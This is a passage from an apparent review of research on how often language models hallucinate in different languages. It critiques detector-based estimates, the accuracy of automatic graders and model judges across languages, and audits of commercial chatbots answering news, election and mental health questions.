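Ul Islam and colleagues defend GPT-4's labels by noting that the two sets of estimates, for three models in the five languages, have a correlation of 0.83. But a high correlation was likely anyway, because both sets are based on the same flagged tokens and differ only in five multipliers.

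The human labels also aren't fully independent of GPT-4's. Annotators had to reach 40% agreement with GPT-4 on a trial to join the study. When several people had marked the same passage, the team kept the labels of whoever agreed with GPT-4 most. The passages contained errors that GPT-4 had inserted, so even the human labels don't show how well the detector finds mistakes that models make unprompted.

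### The prevalence problem

Even with perfect labels, the formula would have another flaw, because precision depends on how common hallucinations are in the text. When they are rare, the detector has fewer real errors to find but still raises false alarms on correct text, so a smaller share of its flags are right. Precision measured on a test set full of errors is therefore too high for ordinary answers, which contain fewer errors.

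Consider a detector that flags 80% of hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. On a test set where 30% of tokens are hallucinated, its precision is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035), or 87%. On ordinary answers where the true rate is 10%, its precision is only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. Using the 87% figure everywhere gives these estimates:

| True rate | Share of tokens flagged | Estimated rate |
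|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 8.8% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 13.6% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 21.8% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 30.0% |

A model that never hallucinated would get an estimated rate of 5.5%, close to the figure for Sindhi. If the true rates in two languages were 10% and 5%, the estimated rate for the first would be only 1.4 times that for the second. The Rogan–Gladen correction described earlier avoids this because it uses specificity, the share of correct tokens that the detector does not flag, which doesn't depend on how common errors are.

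The paper doesn't report specificity, so the size of this bias in the real estimates is unknown. But the test passages contain many errors. GPT-4 wrote answers of three to five sentences and inserted an average of nearly five errors into each. People marked about six errors per passage in German and about two in Arabic, so the bias probably differs between languages.

Both problems make it harder to detect a correlation between a language's hallucination rate and its digital resources. Errors in the multipliers add noise to each language's estimated rate, and the prevalence problem makes real differences between languages appear smaller. The finding of no correlation is therefore weak evidence that models hallucinate equally often in all 30 languages.

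### Topics and missing languages

The questions in each language come from that language's Wikipedia, so the topics differ. The team kept only articles of at least 2,000 characters that many people had edited, which left 519 in Sindhi and 186 in Hindi, compared with nearly 1,000 in most of the larger languages. In a small Wikipedia, the articles that pass this filter may mostly be about well-known subjects. Models would then get easier questions in Sindhi than in German, which could hide a weakness in Sindhi.

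Ul Islam and colleagues planned to cover more language families, but dropped languages such as Amharic, Aymara, Hausa and Tamil because GPT-4 and Gemini wrote them too poorly to build test data. Small models probably write even worse Hausa than GPT-4 did, so the study is missing the languages most likely to show a link between resources and hallucination. It doesn't include English either.

An answer can also have a low hallucination rate because it contains few factual claims. The team read 60 answers from Aya 8B in Arabic and German and found that 10% repeated words or sentences and 5% said "I don't know". Most of the others were fluent and relevant. Short, vague or repetitive answers in Sindhi would also give the detector little to flag, but the team does not report reading any Sindhi answers.

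### Icelandic answers with the article supplied

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, also used detectors and found a clear difference between languages. Their dataset, MultiWikiQHalluA, tests for faithfulness errors. The model reads a Wikipedia article and answers a question whose answer appears word for word in the text. A small detector for each language flags the tokens that the article doesn't support. The table shows the share of answers with at least one flagged token.

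| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito 32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito 70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

All five models did worst in Icelandic and best in English, but this pattern comes from only four languages, and these rates are not corrected for detector error. The paper reports that the detectors were about 90% accurate in Danish and German but gives no figure for Icelandic. Thoresen and Smart warn that false alarms may be more common in lower-resource languages.

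They also point out that models split words in such languages into more tokens, which gives the detector more chances to raise a false alarm. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, the detector would flag something in 18% of correct 20-token answers and 33% of correct 40-token answers. The share of all tokens flagged is less sensitive to the number of tokens, and it was also highest in Icelandic, at 15% to 20% for the four larger models.

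These results don't contradict the 30-language study. The Icelandic errors may come from poor reading or poor writing instead of missing knowledge. The two studies also share only one language, German.

### Comparing the two main studies

The biography study and the 30-language study may conflict less than they seem to, because they share few low-resource languages, where the gap appears. The two studies have 12 languages in common, nearly all high- or medium-resource. Of the five low-resource languages in the biography study (Bengali, Javanese, Malay, Swahili and Tamil), the 30-language study includes only Malay, for which the biography study had few usable answers.

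One measure also counts claims while the other counts words. In the sentence about Maathai, the wrong year is one of four claims but only one of 16 words, so the error rate is 25% by the first measure and about 6% by the second. If models write long, loosely worded sentences in one language and dense lists of facts in another, the two measures could rank the languages differently.

The choice of models is a less likely explanation. Both studies tested Llama and Aya models with eight billion parameters, and in the biography study the gap was generally larger for small models than for large ones. A gap should therefore have been easier to find in a study of small models.

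The teams could resolve part of the disagreement with answers they already have. Splitting the 30-language answers into claims and running the detector on the biographies would show whether the method or the material accounts for the different results. These tests would still leave out Hausa and Amharic and rely on automatic graders whose accuracy is unknown in most of these languages.

A study that settled the issue would ask the same models the same questions in every language, including those that GPT-4 writes badly, and would cover both internationally known and local subjects. Native speakers would mark a random sample of the models' real answers, using the whole internet instead of one Wikipedia article, and would count false claims, irrelevant answers and refusals separately. Researchers could use these marks to measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity in each language, then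 correct its results on a much larger set of answers.

Ul Islam and colleagues spent $4,581 on human labels for about 1,500 passages in five languages, or roughly $3 per passage. At that price, labeling 300 answers in each of 30 languages would cost about $27,000. If scores vary by about 20 points from one answer to the next, as they did in the biography study's lower-resource languages, each language's average would have a margin of error of a little over 2 points.

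Finding the annotators would probably be harder than paying them. Even in the five high-resource languages, most people who passed the trial left because the work was so demanding.

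## Tests of the graders and detectors themselves

To correct a model's Bengali score for grader error, a team needs to know how accurate the grader is in Bengali, but most teams don't measure this. The studies that do measure it cover programs that compare text, language models that mark answers, and detectors.

### Right answers that programs mark wrong

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) built mTREx, a dataset with about 2,500 questions on each of three topics: capitals, the countries that places are in, and official languages. GPT-4o-mini translated the English questions into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The team checked 600 translations and found about 90% of them correct.

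A program marks an answer right if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. One question is about the capital of Irion County, Texas, which is Mertzon. The Hindi answer key spells the name with the letter for *j*. Hindi writers often put a dot under that letter to show a *z*, and the program would mark that spelling wrong.

To test the program, a person marked 50 of Llama 70B's answers for each topic and language. The table shows how often the program's mark agreed with the person's.

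| Language | Capitals | Countries | Official languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| German | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Hindi | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Bengali | 82% | 96% | 78% |
| Urdu | 80% | 94% | 96% |

In English, the program typically erred by accepting wrong answers. For example, the capital of Houghton County is Houghton, so an answer that named the wrong town but repeated the county's name passed. In the other languages, most errors were rejections of right answers. Both kinds of error exaggerate the gap between languages. Llama 70B scored 86% on capitals in English and about 44% in Hindi. If every error went in the usual direction for its language, the true scores would be 76% and 64%, and the gap would be 12 points instead of 42. That is the extreme case, and 50 answers give only a rough estimate of the program's accuracy, but grading errors could explain much of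 the gap.

Number formats cause similar trouble. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used marking script for MGSM, the translated mathematics test. The script read 2.000, a way of writing two thousand in French, as 2. It also failed on Bengali numerals, which Google's Gemma models often used. After the researchers fixed the script and corrected faulty questions, Gemma 3 27B's Bengali score rose from 45% to 91%. GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, and just over half of that improvement came from reading French numbers correctly.

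Looser matching can introduce its own bias. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary test, accepts other inflected forms of the right word. It also accepts synonyms when the answer is in English, but not when it is in a low-resource language, because the team had no synonym dictionaries for those languages. The marking is therefore stricter for low-resource languages, where models are weakest.

### Three ways of marking TruthfulQA

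*Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) compares human marking with two automatic methods. Professionals translated TruthfulQA's 817 questions into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and people marked four models' answers to 100 of the questions in each language.

The first automatic method is multiple choice. The model doesn't write anything. A program adds up the probability that the model gives to a list of true answers and compares it with the probability of the false ones. The second is a model judge, a version of Gemma 2 9B that the team trained on marked answers. These are the average truthfulness scores of the three chat models that people also marked:

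| Marked by | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (100 questions) | 69% | 68% | 65% | 60% | 48% |
| Model judge (817 questions) | 75% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 57% |
| Multiple choice (817 questions) | 58% | 59% | 58% | 59% | 52% |

The gap between English and Basque was 21 points when people graded the answers, 18 points with the automated judge, and only 6 points on multiple choice. Multiple choice may miss most of the gap because a model can prefer a true Basque sentence to a false one and still write something false when it has to answer in Basque. Multilingual rankings that use only multiple-choice tests could miss similar gaps.

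The judge did this well only after the right training. Cohen's kappa measures how far two markers agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These are the judges' kappas with the human marks:

| Judge and training data | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B, English | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
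| Gemma 2 9B, all five languages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first judge was nearly useless in Basque, but tests only in English would have shown nothing wrong with it. Machine-translated training examples were enough to make the third judge much better. This is encouraging for languages without marked answers of their own, provided that translation into them is good.

Even an accurate judge can produce misleading scores if the marking rules are poor. On TruthfulQA, models without chat training seemed more truthful in Galician (54%) than in English (46%), but in Galician they often answered "I have no comment", which the benchmark counts as truthful.

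### How well model judges agree with native speakers

Most research on model judges has been in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) surveys papers from the field's main archive and identifies 33 that used a model judge in multilingual or low-resource work. In 23, the researchers compared the judge's decisions with human judgments or known answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. Eight reported no check at all, including three that judged text in low-resource languages such as Nepali and Yorùbá.

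The most cited warning about such judges comes from Fu and Liu, who gave five models the same answers in several languages and asked whether they were correct. Over five tasks and 25 languages, the average kappa between a judge's marks in different languages was only about 0.3. This low figure overstates the disagreement, because every answer was correct. A good judge would mark nearly all of them correct, and kappa can then be low even when the marks rarely differ. On reading questions, GPT-3.5 marked 98% of the answers correct and had a kappa of 0.14, but those figures imply that its marks in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. GPT-4o's marks on mathematics are more worrying, since they agreed only about 80% of the time. The study also can't show whether judges miss more false answers in some languages, because it didn't include any.

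Comparisons with native speakers are more informative, but they don't show a consistent pattern. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash and a native speaker marked 1,238 answers to questions about Igbo customs, such as what it means when a kola nut breaks into exactly five pieces. They agreed closely on the quality of the language (kappa 0.83) but barely agreed on whether the content was true to Igbo culture (kappa below 0.12), for which Gemini's marks were much higher than the speaker's. But the speaker was the only human marker and gave every answer the same score for truth as for richness of detail, so the study needs a second human marker to establish how much of the disagreement is due to Gemini's errors.

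*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found the opposite bias, with GPT-5.2 mostly giving lower marks than native speakers did to language-tutoring answers in ten African languages. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Their scores correlated on grammar (0.46) but not significantly on whether the text was proper Bashkir (0.16). The judges also ranked a version of GPT-2, a much older design, above a Yandex model that the speakers preferred.

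Running a judge repeatedly doesn't reveal its systematic errors, because a judge can be consistently wrong, as *When Languages Disagree* (2026) points out. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked passages in AI-generated stories. Its markings in Hausa were similar across three runs, with an overlap score of 0.82 out of 1, but their overlap with the human annotators' markings was 0.08, or 0.20 when partial matches counted. The annotators often disagreed with one another too, so the judge's errors don't explain all of the mismatch.

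Judging culture, style or teaching is harder than marking a short factual answer against a reference. On MSQA, for example, human checkers nearly always agreed with the model grader. These low figures therefore apply to tests such as IndQA, whose graders judge long answers about culture, but they don't show that graders of SimpleQA-style tests are equally unreliable.

One remedy is to let the judge work in English. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) has models translate English sentences into languages such as Dzongkha and back again, so the judges compare two English texts. A factuality test would first have to translate the answers into English, and translation loses information. When Shah gave Llama the correct evidence, it judged 80% of English claims correctly but only 18% of Romanian ones. Translating the Romanian claims into English raised the latter figure to 51%.

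### Detectors that decline less than the models do

A detector doesn't need a reference answer once it is in use, which would greatly help in languages with few benchmarks. Datta and colleagues built mTREx to test whether detectors get worse in a language as fast as the models they monitor. They also used science and humanities questions from Global-MMLU in every language except Urdu. The monitored models were two Mistral and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

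The first detector is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model generates the first token of an answer. The researchers trained two versions, each using different internal signals, on answers they had already marked. The other two need no training. They sample 20 more answers to the same question and check whether these agree. SelfCheckGPT compares the wording of the answers, while semantic entropy groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. In both methods, disagreement among the answers suggests that the model is guessing.

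The table compares English and Bengali results, averaged over the four models, for a classifier trained and tested in the same language. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Questions | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Bengali | AUROC, English | AUROC, Bengali | TPHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% | 28% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Countries | 78% | 28% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| Official languages | 81% | 31% | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.70 |
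| Science exams | 61% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Humanities exams | 66% | 42% | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

The last column is a measure that Datta and colleagues devised, the Task Performance to Hallucination Ratio:

TPHR = log₁₀(|change in accuracy| / |change in AUROC|)

Both changes are differences from English, in points out of 100. For capitals, accuracy fell by 49 points and AUROC by 5, so the ratio is 9.8 and the TPHR, its base-10 logarithm, is 0.99. A TPHR of 0 means that accuracy and AUROC changed equally, and a TPHR of 1 means that accuracy changed ten times as much as AUROC.

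A high TPHR can come from very little evidence. The formula does not account for whether the detector got better or worse, and a tiny change in AUROC makes the ratio very large. Mistral 24B's TPHR for Bengali capitals was 1.71 because accuracy fell by 51 points while AUROC rose by one. A two-point change in AUROC would have given 1.41, and with about 500 test questions, AUROC could easily move that much by chance.

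The ratio also compares two different scales, because accuracy on capitals can fall almost to zero, while a detector that scores 0.5 is no better than chance. A fairer measure is how much of its lead over chance each one lost. For capitals in Bengali, the models lost 64% of their accuracy and the detector lost 17% of its lead, so the detector held up much better. On the humanities questions, where guessing gets a quarter right, the models and the detector each lost 59% of their lead. Grimbly also found a large drop in African languages on translated exam questions. The encouraging finding therefore applies to short factual questions and not to exams.

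Another weakness of the detector's scores is that the string-matching program graded the mTREx answers. If its grading mistakes were random, they would make the detector look worse than it was in Bengali. But a trained classifier might learn which names the program tends to reject, which would make the detector look better.

### Moving a detector to a new language

Detectors did much worse in languages that were missing from their training data. These are average AUROCs on capitals for the version of the classifier that reads the model's attention scores:

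| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Datta and colleagues found that a classifier trained only in English did little better than chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Paganelli and colleagues had found that English-trained probes transferred well to other languages, but they tested mathematics problems and recorded the model's activity before it began to answer. Datta and colleagues recorded it from the last layer during the first token of the answer, when the model is choosing a word in a particular language, so the signal may be more specific to that language.

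Training such a classifier for Hausa would require marked Hausa answers. Datta and colleagues used about 2,000 for each topic and language, more than twice the number of questions in HalluScore. In under-tested languages, then, this kind of detector can extend a benchmark but can't replace one.

### False statements in four South African languages

In *Multi-Hall-SA*, Ralethe and Buys (2026) found that error detection was clearly worse outside English. They took facts from a South African government website that publishes the same information in English, isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert matching errors into both versions in each language pair by changing a date, number, place or organisation. Native or near-native speakers checked a sample of 2,000 pairs, and both checkers approved 90% of them.

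Four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters labelled 3,500 statements per language, half of them false, as "factual" or "hallucination". In a second test, they also received up to five related facts from a database. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Model | English | Other four languages | English, with facts | Other four, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.4 | 87.1 |
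| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 83.7 | 79.4 |
| T0++ | 76.2 | 63.5 | 82.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 54.8 | 76.8 | 64.6 |

The abstract reports that models detect "up to 23.6% fewer hallucinations" in the South African languages. That figure is the relative drop in Llama's F1 score, from 72 to 55 after rounding, not a count of hallucinations. It also isn't the largest drop, since Llama's score fell by 29% in Sepedi. F1 is a poor guide to skill here because a program that called every statement a hallucination would score 67, higher than Llama's score in any of the four languages.

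The models missed just over a fifth of the hallucinations they had caught in English, but wrongly flagged only about 5% of the true statements they had accepted in English. Anyone using them as detectors would therefore tend to underestimate hallucination in these languages.

Ralethe and Buys report that supplying models with facts narrowed the gap with English by 59.4% on average. The F1 scores in the table imply that it narrowed by about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. Ralethe and Buys also warn that the database was unusually well matched to the questions, so an ordinary search tool would help less. The example prompt in their appendix includes English translations of the Zulu facts and the statement. The translations may be only for readers of the paper, but if the models also saw them, some of the improvement came from reading English.

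### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the explanation may be that Datta and colleagues read models' internal signals, while Ralethe and Buys asked models for a verdict. Those signals might reflect uncertainty that a model can't express in its answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy don't read internal activity and also held up fairly well. On capitals in Bengali, their AUROCs differed from the English ones by 8 and 10 points, while accuracy dropped by 49.

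It probably matters more whose statements the models were judging. All three of Datta and colleagues' detectors assess a model's own answer. A model that doesn't know a country's capital may name a different town each time it is asked, and a detector can detect this inconsistency without knowing the right answer. But a model can't reject a Zulu sentence about which department issues identity documents unless it understands the sentence and knows the fact. This would also explain why supplying the facts helped so much.

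*HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) made the task easier still. GPT-4 inserted errors into sentences from English, Arabic and Turkish biographies. Models received both the original and altered sentences, and only had to identify whether the error concerned a name, a relationship or the whole sentence. Most models did better in Arabic than in English. Phi-4, for example, was right 69% of the time in Arabic, 66% in English and 61% in Turkish. The sentences differ between languages, so this isn't evidence that models are better at Arabic. It does suggest that the gap with English can disappear when a model is given the correct sentence, at least in languages with as much text as Arabic.

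The scoring also differed. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks answers, while F1 depends on the model's threshold for separating "factual" from "hallucination". A model that labeled answers "factual" more readily in Zulu could lose F1 without getting worse at ranking, and the many missed hallucinations are consistent with such a shift. The languages may matter as well, since the two studies share only English, and Zulu and Sepedi have far less text online than Hindi or Bengali. Running the sampling detectors on models' own Zulu answers would help separate these explanations and would require no training data, only Zulu questions with human-marked answers.

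## Audits of deployed chatbots in several languages

Most of the benchmarks described so far test a model without web search, but people use chatbot products that combine a model with other software. When someone asks a chatbot about a new election rule, the company's software may search the web, choose which pages the model reads, pass the question to a cheaper model and filter the reply. A search can supply a fact that the model never learned, and a bad page can cause an error the model would not otherwise have made. Audits of these products therefore provide a separate kind of evidence, although many use the developer's programming interface (API) instead of the app.

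### Same-day news in six languages

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on the day's news from 9 to 22 February 2026. They took articles from six BBC services, whose local journalists write their own stories. Each day, they used Gemini 3 Flash to turn these articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in the service's language and with five options each. This produced 2,100 questions, or 350 per language. The chatbots could search the web. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

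| Model | English (US and Canada) | French (Africa) | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
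| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 |

Every model did worst in Hindi. Average scores in the other four languages were within 2.4 points of English, so scores don't fall by a fixed amount outside English. Even Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, made about three times as many mistakes in Hindi as in English. Chance doesn't explain the Hindi result. A score of 90% on 350 questions has a margin of error of about 3 points, or a little more here because some questions came from the same article.

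The questions differed between languages, though. BBC Hindi publishes more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and models did worse on these topics in every language. When Suzgun and colleagues compared questions on the same topic, the gap shrank but didn't disappear.

The multiple-choice format may also hide gaps in other languages. On one day in April, the team asked 150 new questions both with and without answer options. Without the options, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower overall, but GPT-5's accuracy in Arabic was 32 points lower, a difference of only 8 questions out of 25. Still, multiple choice also hid most of the gap between English and Basque on TruthfulQA, so the high Arabic scores here may overstate accuracy too.

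### How far the sources explain the Hindi gap

Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them the chatbot found no relevant page, and in 32.7% it found a page on the right topic but with different details. These shares are approximate, since all three models assigned the same cause to only a little over half of the errors.

The answer key follows the BBC, so an answer can count as wrong without being false. For a Hindi question about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian, BBC Hindi gave 7%, but the chatbot answered from English-language pages, which gave 10% to 12%. In an English example, Grok 4 calculated from published ratings that the television series *Dawson's Creek* averaged 4.95 million viewers, but the BBC article said about six million. These error rates therefore measure disagreement with a particular article and aren't hallucination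 rates.

Suzgun and colleagues found that chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and they think that English pages displace Hindi ones. But reliance on English pages can't by itself explain why the chatbots did worst in Hindi. English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of the Hindi citations, and it was also among the three most cited sites in Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where the chatbots did well. In Russian, English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together had 5.4% of citations, compared with 2.2% for the most cited Russian outlet.

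With web search switched off, GPT-5 scored about 60% in Hindi and 58% in English, so the gap between the languages appeared only when it could search. Search added 31 points in English and 15 in Hindi. Grok 4 cited BBC News eight or nine times a day in each of the other languages but only about twice a day in Hindi, which suggests that its search tool had trouble finding the Hindi articles. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that search engines index pages in Devanagari, the Hindi script, less thoroughly. They sent every request from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages, so a user in Delhi might get better results.

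The team also tested questions containing a false detail, but only in English. On these questions, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. Models tested in BHRAM-IL handled false premises worse in Indian languages than in English, so the Hindi gap could be wider when users misremember the news.

### The 16-point gap in election answers

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six chatbots on US election rules for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they put 20 questions about each of ten states to every chatbot in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, such as whether one can vote by mail, and five contained misleading claims about past controversies.

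In their key findings, de la Fuente and colleagues give the drop in Spanish as "16 percent". It is 16 percentage points, and it applies only to the ordinary questions:

| Answer | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete | 71% | 55% |
| Incomplete or unclear | 16% | about 27% |
| Outdated or inaccurate | 12% | 18% |

About 64% of the 16-point drop comes from answers that were right but left something out, such as a deadline or the option of casting a provisional ballot. The standard was strict, because the reference answers listed every exception and pending change that a voter might need. The 6-point rise in outdated or inaccurate answers is the closest figure to a hallucination gap, and it means there were half again as many false answers in Spanish. Omissions can also cause someone to lose their vote. A multiple-choice test would miss them, which may partly explain why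 this gap is larger than the gaps for French or Arabic in the news audit.

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in English, at 89%, and lost 7 points in Spanish. Grok 4.3 lost 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 14, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark each lost more than 20. The team asked each question only once and scored each model on 150 answers per language, so GPT-5.5's drop could be partly due to chance.

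The comparison between languages is fairly strong for an audit. The chatbots were asked parallel questions about the same facts, and one team of analysts marked the answers in both languages against one set of reference answers. The analysts also rechecked 300 answers to the questions where the marks differed most between languages. This recheck would be more likely to catch marking errors that exaggerated the gap than errors that hid it.

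The gap nearly disappeared on the misleading questions, where the chatbots refuted the false claim 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish. News outlets had already debunked many of these claims, and refuting a well-known falsehood requires less detail than explaining how to correct a rejected ballot in Arizona.

A shortage of sources doesn't explain the Spanish results well, because the chatbots cited a similar mix of sites in both languages, most often government ones. They may have searched less in Spanish. On the misleading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no citations. On the ordinary questions, fewer than one in ten Spanish answers without citations were complete. De la Fuente and colleagues don't report how many Spanish answers to the ordinary questions lacked citations. If it was also one in six, those answers would account for roughly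 half of the 16-point difference.

### News answers marked by 22 broadcasters

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to cover more languages in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries marked 2,709 answers in 14 languages. They used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025 and asked 30 shared questions, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake.

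The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. This figure includes missing sources, missing context and opinion presented as fact, so it is not an error rate, though it is sometimes taken for one. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and much of that came from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers.

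The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, and the share with accuracy problems from 8% to 40%. The EBU warns that the study was "not designed to provide comparisons between countries or languages". Each broadcaster marked only about 120 answers, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. If every broadcaster's true rate of significant problems were 45%, chance alone would still produce results from roughly 36% to 54%. The observed range is wider, so something besides chance differed between broadcasters, but it may not have been the language.

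Scores may differ because the markers applied the scale differently. The organisers tried to get everyone to apply it in the same way, but they expect that some differences remained. The questions also differed slightly because each broadcaster told the chatbots to use its own website where possible. A broadcaster whose site is hard to search would get worse answers in any language. Three French-language broadcasters took part, from Belgium, Canada and France. Comparing their results would show how much scores vary within one language, and having their journalists mark each other's answers would show whether low scores came from strict marking or poor answers.

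The EBU also says that chatbots misrepresent the news whatever the language. The results support this in that even in the best set, 26% of answers had significant problems, but they don't show that chatbots are equally unreliable in all 14 languages. The study covered Georgian and 13 languages of the European Union, Norway or Ukraine, so it provides no evidence about Arabic, Bengali or Hausa.

Answers in English were more likely to include at least one web link. This finding depends less on the markers, because a program can check for links. The Georgian broadcaster reported that most of the answers it received relied on English-language summaries, even though it had asked for its own reporting.

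The EBU doesn't appear to have published a second international round in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a July report on an EBU event, still cites the 2025 figures.

### Whether search closes the gap

Deployed products are hard to compare with and without search, so the cleanest evidence comes from an experiment with open models. Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026), in *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, gave nine models the same 125 medical exam questions in six languages. The models answered first from memory and then with ten pages from an English web search. These are the average percentages of right answers:

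| Language | From memory | With English pages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 76.0 |
| Spanish | 69.4 | 77.2 |
| French | 69.9 | 78.0 |
| Italian | 69.2 | 77.7 |
| Basque | 55.6 | 68.2 |
| Kazakh | 54.4 | 66.9 |

Search roughly halved the gap between English and the two low-resource languages, from 17 to 8 points for Basque and from 18 to 9 for Kazakh. Scores in Spanish, French and Italian overtook those in English, though by margins that could be due to chance. Yeginbergen and colleagues report that a mixture of English and local pages worked best for Basque and Kazakh. The largest models gained little or nothing from search in English, but some still gained a lot in languages where they were weaker. With search, Qwen2.5 72B fell from 84% to 82% in English and rose from 54% to 66% in Basque.

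Medicine suits this approach because a diagnosis doesn't depend on where the patient lives, and English pages describe it. The Hindi news questions were about local events that English pages covered differently or not at all, and for these a gap appeared only with search. Search can make up for facts a model never learned, but only if someone has published them on a page the search tool can find.

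*MLAIRE* (2026) reports that models answering questions in other languages were less accurate with an English passage containing the answer than with a passage of the same meaning in the language of the question. The language of the question also affects which page a model follows when pages contradict each other. In *Where's Waldo?* (2026), models read the same English and local Wikipedia articles whichever language the question was in. Their answers differed little between question languages when one article lacked the fact, but much more when the two articles contradicted each other. A chatbot could therefore give different figures for the number of Indian sailors when asked in Hindi and in English, even if it read the same pages.

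For *Sources of Truth* (2026), Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues recorded which pages chatbots cited in answers to mental health questions. In June and July 2026, they questioned ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview in seven languages, using the free products as an ordinary visitor would. On the three questions asked in every language, answers averaged 12.3 citations in English and 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT cited no sources in 33% of its answers in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 23% of those in Japanese. AI Overview cited none in 30% of its Hindi answers. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 answers. Perplexity cited about nine or ten pages in every language, so a product can avoid giving answers without sources.

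The citations also became less local in languages with fewer resources. National web domains, such as .jp for Japan, supplied 38% of the citations in Japanese and Spanish but 3.3% in Twi and Nepali. These figures understate how many cited pages were in the user's language, because international sites host translations. When Nguyen and colleagues counted the translated pages too, the share for Twi rose from 2.5% to 37.6%. A translated American page may describe depression well, but someone in Ghana who asks about suicidal thoughts needs a telephone number that works there. The audit didn't check whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how often chatbots gave the wrong number.

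### Products that change during a test

A benchmark score applies to a particular model, but a product can change while researchers are still testing it. During States United's *AI and Elections*, an audit of answers to voters, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026. Answers can also improve within months. The BBC found significant problems in 51% of answers in its first test and 37% in its part of the later EBU study.

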